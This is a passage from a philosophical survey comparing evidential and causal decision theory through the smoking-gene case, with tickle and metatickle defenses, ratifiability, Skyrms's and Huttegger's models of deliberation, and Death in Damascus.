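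In one case, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is already about to break it. If you threw a rock too, yours would deflect theirs and break the window, but throwing would take some effort. Hedden grants that every existing causal theory tells you not to throw, but thinks this conflicts with the idea of choosing acts that cause good results. Gallow answers that "causal" in the theory's name refers to influence, meaning what your choice makes a difference to. Your throw would cause the window to break, but it would have no influence on whether the window breaks. In calling the probability "very low", Armendt likewise fails to separate causation from influence.

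Lewis's formula also counts the value of a walk to someone who simply likes walking, because it assigns value to the act and the hypothesis together. Hedden suspects that a causal theory will leave this value out, since a walk does not cause itself. But in Gallow's example, where the person also cares about dessert but cannot affect it, the walk scores 3 and staying at home scores 1.

The hardest case is a choice between two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. If Q is outside your influence, B seems to dominate. But you cannot take B while Q is true, so B can only lose. Hedden concludes that causal decision theory wrongly forbids A. Gallow replies that a dependency hypothesis must be compatible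 with every available act, which rules out Q. He grants that if the counterfactuals hold the whole past fixed, Lewis's theory favors A only for someone more than 9/11 confident of taking it. But the same is true of Hedden's theory, because the result comes from the counterfactuals that both theories use.

Gallow's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The remaining disagreement is about what to do if there is no fact about which outcome would result. Hedden thinks there would then be no fact about the chances either, which favors Sobel and Joyce's formula over Lewis's. Hedden's only objection to Joyce is that Joyce should not call himself a causal decision theorist.

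The smoker doesn't need to settle this dispute to decide whether to smoke. They believe that cigarettes neither produce cancer nor influence who gets it, all the formulas count the pleasure of smoking, and having the gene is compatible with either act. Under Hedden's theory, as under the others, they should smoke.

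## Whether an evidentialist would smoke too

Some evidentialists think Jeffrey's formula also recommends smoking, provided the smoker allows for what they know about themselves. In his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells agrees that a player in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, but he does not think this is a reason to give up the formula. He argues that the formula, correctly applied, recommends the same choices as causal decision theory in all the alleged counterexamples. If he is right, the smoker can reach the right decision without Skyrms's K's.

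### From tickles to metatickles

The defense starts with how the gene causes people to smoke. Perhaps it gives them a craving. Such a felt sign of the common cause is called a *tickle*. A smoker who notices the craving has already learned that they probably have the gene, so lighting a cigarette gives them no further evidence of it.

The gene may not produce any distinctive feeling, though. In a 1981 paper and then in the book, Eells replaced the tickle with something that every agent has, namely their beliefs and desires. The agent's knowledge of these is a *metatickle*. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument for the smoking gene, writing T for a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires:

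1. The gene leads a rational person to smoke only by giving them beliefs and desires that make smoking the best choice.
2. So among people who share the beliefs and desires T, those with the gene are no more likely to smoke than those without it: P(smoke | T & gene) = P(smoke | T & no gene).
3. The smoker accepts this and knows their own beliefs and desires. T therefore has a probability of 1 and drops out, leaving P(smoke | gene) = P(smoke | no gene).
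4. Independence works in both directions, so P(gene | smoke) = P(gene | refrain).

The metatickle now screens off smoking from the gene. The gene is equally probable whether the agent smokes or refrains, as in Skyrms's formula, so V equals U and smoking is better by 1.8 utiles. Suppose a smoker's desires make the probability of the gene about .85. Smoking is then worth −738.1 to them and refraining −739.9. The probable gene lowers the value of smoking as much as it did for the naive evidentialist, but it now lowers the value of refraining too.

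A gene might also affect how people reason, perhaps by changing the decision rule they follow. According to Khan, Eells replied that a rational agent will think any such influence is too small to matter compared with their training and the other causes of their rationality.

### How much correlation can remain

Self-knowledge has to remove almost all of the correlation. Eells and Armendt do not calculate how much, but it follows from Armendt's figures that

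V(smoke) − V(refrain) = 1.8 − 690 × [P(gene | smoke) − P(gene | refrain)]

The 690 is how many utiles worse off a person is with the gene than without it, whether or not they smoke. For the naive evidentialist, the difference in brackets is about .696, so refraining is better by about 478 utiles. Smoking is better only when the difference is below 1.8/690, or about .0026.

Khan derives the general form of this threshold, which is the bonus for choosing the dominant act divided by the difference in value between the good state and the bad one. In Newcomb's problem, with the usual payoffs, it is .001.

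To see how demanding this is, suppose that the gene works only through a craving, and that 85 per cent of people with the craving have the gene, compared with 15 per cent of those without it. A smoker is 99 per cent sure that they have the craving. Lighting up would make them 99.5 per cent sure, and refraining would make them 98.5 per cent sure. The probability that they have the gene is therefore only .007 higher if they smoke. But this difference lowers the expected utility of smoking by 4.8 utiles, while the pleasure of smoking adds only 1.8, so even a smoker this sure of the craving refrains.

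### Smokers who do not fully know themselves

David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the defense works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that a decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, such as someone who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires". The smoker who is 99 per cent sure of the craving is a mild example of such an agent.

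Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that causal decision theory idealizes too, since few people can weigh every relevant causal relationship. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and he thinks an agent must have access to their own beliefs and desires to be guided by either theory. He adds, following Stalnaker, that this access need not be conscious.

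That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it does not fully answer Lewis. With Armendt's figures, the causal theorist advises smoking however likely the gene is, so a smoker who misjudges their own desires can still follow the advice. The evidentialist's advice changes if a small doubt remains.

Arif Ahmed endorses the tickle defense in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He suggests that nobody could apply a decision rule without knowing their own beliefs and desires. Schwarz objects in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that the rule only requires people to choose the best act given the beliefs and desires they actually have, which they could do while knowing nothing about them.

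Ahmed also suggests that deliberation could supply the missing knowledge, because a person who decides to smoke learns something about their desires. Schwarz replies that the person learns this too late. While they are undecided, smoking remains bad news. Once they are certain that they will smoke, refraining has probability 0 and its V is undefined.

Ahmed has another argument that uses a weaker premise. Suppose the smoker knows that smoking is worse news than refraining, and knows that if they refrain, it will be for that reason. Refraining would then show only that they follow evidential decision theory, which has nothing to do with the gene. Smoking would therefore not be worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

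Schwarz answers Ahmed's argument with a version of the case in which you cannot tell by introspection whether you have the gene. The gene gives its carriers such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You do not have it, and you slightly prefer smoking but strongly prefer to avoid cancer. Since everyone with the gene smokes, refraining would be excellent evidence that you lack it, so evidential decision theory favors refraining while causal decision theory favors smoking. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent. If it is, Ahmed's argument does not cover it, and the defense again depends on self-knowledge.

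### A gene that acts on the hand

The defense also assumes that the gene affects smoking only through the smoker's reasons. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that also affects whether people carry out their intentions. Suppose a smoker's self-knowledge leaves the probability of the gene at .5. They are equally likely to decide either way, and their decision is no evidence about the gene. But people with the gene who decide to refrain still smoke one time in a hundred. Smoking then raises the probability of the gene to .5025, and refraining lowers it to .4975. The .005 difference is nearly twice the threshold, so refraining has the higher V again.

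Eells originally assumed that the common cause screens off its effects from one another, a pattern called a conjunctive fork. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) dropped this assumption and based the defense on the nature of rational deliberation. According to Armendt (1988), they held that an agent should regard the direction of any slip between choice and action as random with respect to the outcome. Someone who expected to do the same thing however they deliberated would have no reason to deliberate. They concluded that decision theory is inappropriate to the extent that slips are not random, so its errors in those cases count little against the evidential version.

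Armendt replies that slips can be biased without making the outcome inevitable. The smoker in the example above will carry out their decision at least 99 per cent of the time, so they have good reason to deliberate.

Ahmed has a better answer, which Schwarz also accepts. If the smoker's hand may not move as they intend, their real options are to *try* to smoke and to try to refrain. In this example, trying to smoke is no evidence of the gene, so it has the higher V, by just under 1.8 utiles.

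### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey developed a related defense that does not mention common causes. In his view, people act on the probabilities they have at the end of deliberation, not the ones they start with. He turned this idea into a test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best assuming the agent will finally choose it.

Skyrms made the ratifiability test precise in 1990. Let U(B | A) be the K-expectation of B once the agent has updated on the fact that they will do A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every available act B.

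| Supposition | K-expectation of smoking | K-expectation of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| The smoker will smoke | −738.1 | −739.9 |
| The smoker will refrain | −258.1 | −259.9 |

Smoking is better in both rows, so smoking is ratifiable and refraining is not.

But the test gives this result only because its figures come from the partition into having and lacking the gene. Skyrms points out that V cannot replace U here, since V for smoking is undefined for an agent who is certain to refrain. An agent who already has the partition can more simply choose the act with the highest U.

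Jeffrey had hoped to avoid the partition by separating decisions from acts. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) explains that the agent supposes they have made a final decision, then compares the V of carrying it out with the V of failing to. This test can give the wrong answer if the agent might slip and act against the decision. If the gene acts on the hand, only a person with the gene would smoke after deciding to refrain. Given a decision to refrain, smoking would therefore prove that the agent has the gene, so refraining passes the test. Van Fraassen's own example, in which two prisoners' slips tend to match, persuaded Jeffrey that his test does not always give the right answer.

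Some philosophers thought that causal decision theory also needed the ratifiability test. Armendt discusses an example from Eells and William Harper, in which a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose C. If the forecast was C, act A pays 5, B pays 2 and C pays 4. If it was not, A pays 1, B pays 3 and C pays 2. Only B is ratifiable, but A has the highest U for an agent who is more than half sure that the forecast was C. Eells and Harper think the agent should choose B. Armendt says the agent should choose A, unless deliberating provides new evidence, in which case the agent should recalculate U. This dispute does not affect the smoker, whose best act is also the only ratifiable one.

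### Deliberation that gets stuck

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to have the self-knowledge their arguments rely on. In 1982 and 1984 Skyrms tried to model the process and found that it need not end where they expected. Huttegger reconstructs the model by assuming that the agent grows more confident of choosing whichever act currently has the higher V, and that the correlation between act and state falls to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

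In the model, an undecided smoker leans towards refraining, because the correlation between smoking and the gene is strong and gives refraining the higher V. The correlation weakens as they become surer that they will refrain. When the difference in the gene's probability between the two acts falls to .0026, the acts have equal V and the smoker's probability of smoking, x, stops changing. If the difference is .696 when x is .5, and shrinks in proportion to x(1 − x), this happens when x is about .0009. Below that, smoking has the higher V, which pushes x back up. Only a smoker who starts out more than 99.9 per cent sure of smoking ends up certain to smoke.

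Skyrms described the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent who stops at this point considers both acts equally good, but causal decision theory rules one of them out.

Eells answered in 1984 with a different model, in which the agent feels some urgency to act and so avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that a preference for quick decisions is not among the preferences that evidential theory uses to evaluate the acts. He also doubts that urgency alone would push the agent towards taking both boxes rather than one.

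### The Nice Demon

In his 1990 paper, Skyrms asked whether any reasonable model of deliberation could make V and U agree for every agent by the time the agent acts. He required the agent's conditional probabilities to change continuously, without jumps. He also required deliberation to be coherent, so that nobody could use the agent's changing probabilities to sell them a set of bets certain to lose. He proved that no such model exists, using a demon who predicts the agent's choice and wants to reward it.

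| | State 1 (demon predicted Act 1) | State 2 (demon predicted Act 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | pays 1, probability .9 | pays 0, probability 0 |
| Act 2 | pays 0, probability 0 | pays 2, probability .1 |

The agent is certain that the demon has predicted correctly, so the two mismatched outcomes have probability 0. If the agent is coherent, that probability stays at 0 throughout deliberation. If deliberation were going to raise it, a bettor could get from the agent, for free, a bet that pays $1 if there is a mismatch, and later sell it back at a profit.

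While the agent is undecided, State 1 is certain given Act 1 and State 2 is certain given Act 2, so the V of Act 1 is always 1 and the V of Act 2 is always 2. If the agent ends up certain to do Act 1, they are also certain of State 1, so Act 1 has a U of 1 and Act 2 has a U of 0. Act 2 still has the higher V, but Act 1 has the higher U. If the agent ends up certain to do Act 2 instead, Act 2 has both the higher V and the higher U, but Act 1 still has a V of 1 and a U of 0.

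The proof rules out a general reconciliation under these conditions, though Skyrms conceded in a note that evidentialists might refuse to let an agent start with such probabilities. It does not show that the defense fails for the smoker. In the demon case, neither act dominates the other, so the act with the highest U depends on what the agent expects to do, whereas smoking has the higher U whatever the smoker expects. The correlation in Armendt's figures is also imperfect, so coherence does not prevent it from fading.

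The same paper shows how strong an assumption self-knowledge can be. If an agent knows that they will choose the act with the highest U, and knows how they would break a tie, they must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. Smoking is the smoker's only ratifiable act, so the probability of refraining would be 0 and its V could not exceed that of smoking. But this agent already follows the causal rule, so the result doesn't help someone trying to reach the same decision by comparing V's.

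Sobel also accepts that removing the correlation is enough where the right act is dominant, but in his Popcorn Problem neither act is. A cinemagoer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. They also believe that the cinema flashes a subliminal message whenever there is popcorn, and that they are likely to go for some only if the message influences them. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, which gives it the higher V. As they deliberate and grow surer that they will go, they also grow surer that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. Even if the correlation then disappears, deliberation has already persuaded them to make a pointless trip. In *The popcorn problem*, Eells (1989) denied that this was a genuine counterexample.

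### Huttegger's model and Khan's limit

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first assumption, that the agent leans towards the act with the higher V, but drops the second, that the correlation fades only as the agent becomes certain of an act. In his model the correlation fades as the agent learns about their own inclinations, and it continues to fade even when the two acts have equal V.

This gets the smoker past the point where Skyrms's agent stopped. At first they lean towards refraining, but they keep reflecting, and once the difference in the gene's probability drops below .0026, they turn back towards smoking. If each round of reflection halved the difference, this would happen in the ninth round, so a smoker who had to act after the eighth would still favor refraining. Given enough time, the smoker becomes certain to smoke.

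Huttegger accepts that reflection may not remove the correlation. An agent's deliberation may cycle without settling, or the agent may believe that a predictor knows things about their choices that they cannot discover themselves. Such an agent thinks that something besides their beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what they do. Huttegger says that they do not see themselves as acting with "integrity", and accepts that the two theories can then give different advice. The model therefore shows how an evidentialist could come to smoke, assuming that reflection reveals enough about the gene's influence, which Lewis doubted.

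Khan confirms that if reflection does remove the correlation, how it does so makes no difference in problems like Newcomb's and the smoker's. The two acts have equal V when the *difference* between two conditional probabilities has a certain fixed value, and as the probabilities converge, their difference must eventually fall below that value.

The details do matter in Death in Damascus. A person must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who reliably predicts the choice, has already decided where to wait. Survival is worth 10 utiles and fleeing costs 1. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the person stays, and b the probability that he is there if they flee. Staying has a V of 10a and fleeing has a V of 9 − 10b, so the two acts have equal V when a + b = .9. In the version of Huttegger's model that Khan finds most plausible, a and b move towards each other at the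 same rate, so their sum never changes. The person will therefore always stay if the sum starts above .9 and always flee if it starts below.

A causal theorist who deliberates as James Joyce describes would instead flee with probability .474, according to Khan, though these payoffs and a 99 per cent reliable Death seem to imply about .449. For Huttegger's agent to reach the same answer by deliberating, a and b would have to move at different rates, and the correlation would have to vanish exactly when the probability of fleeing reached that value. Khan finds such an agreement contrived.
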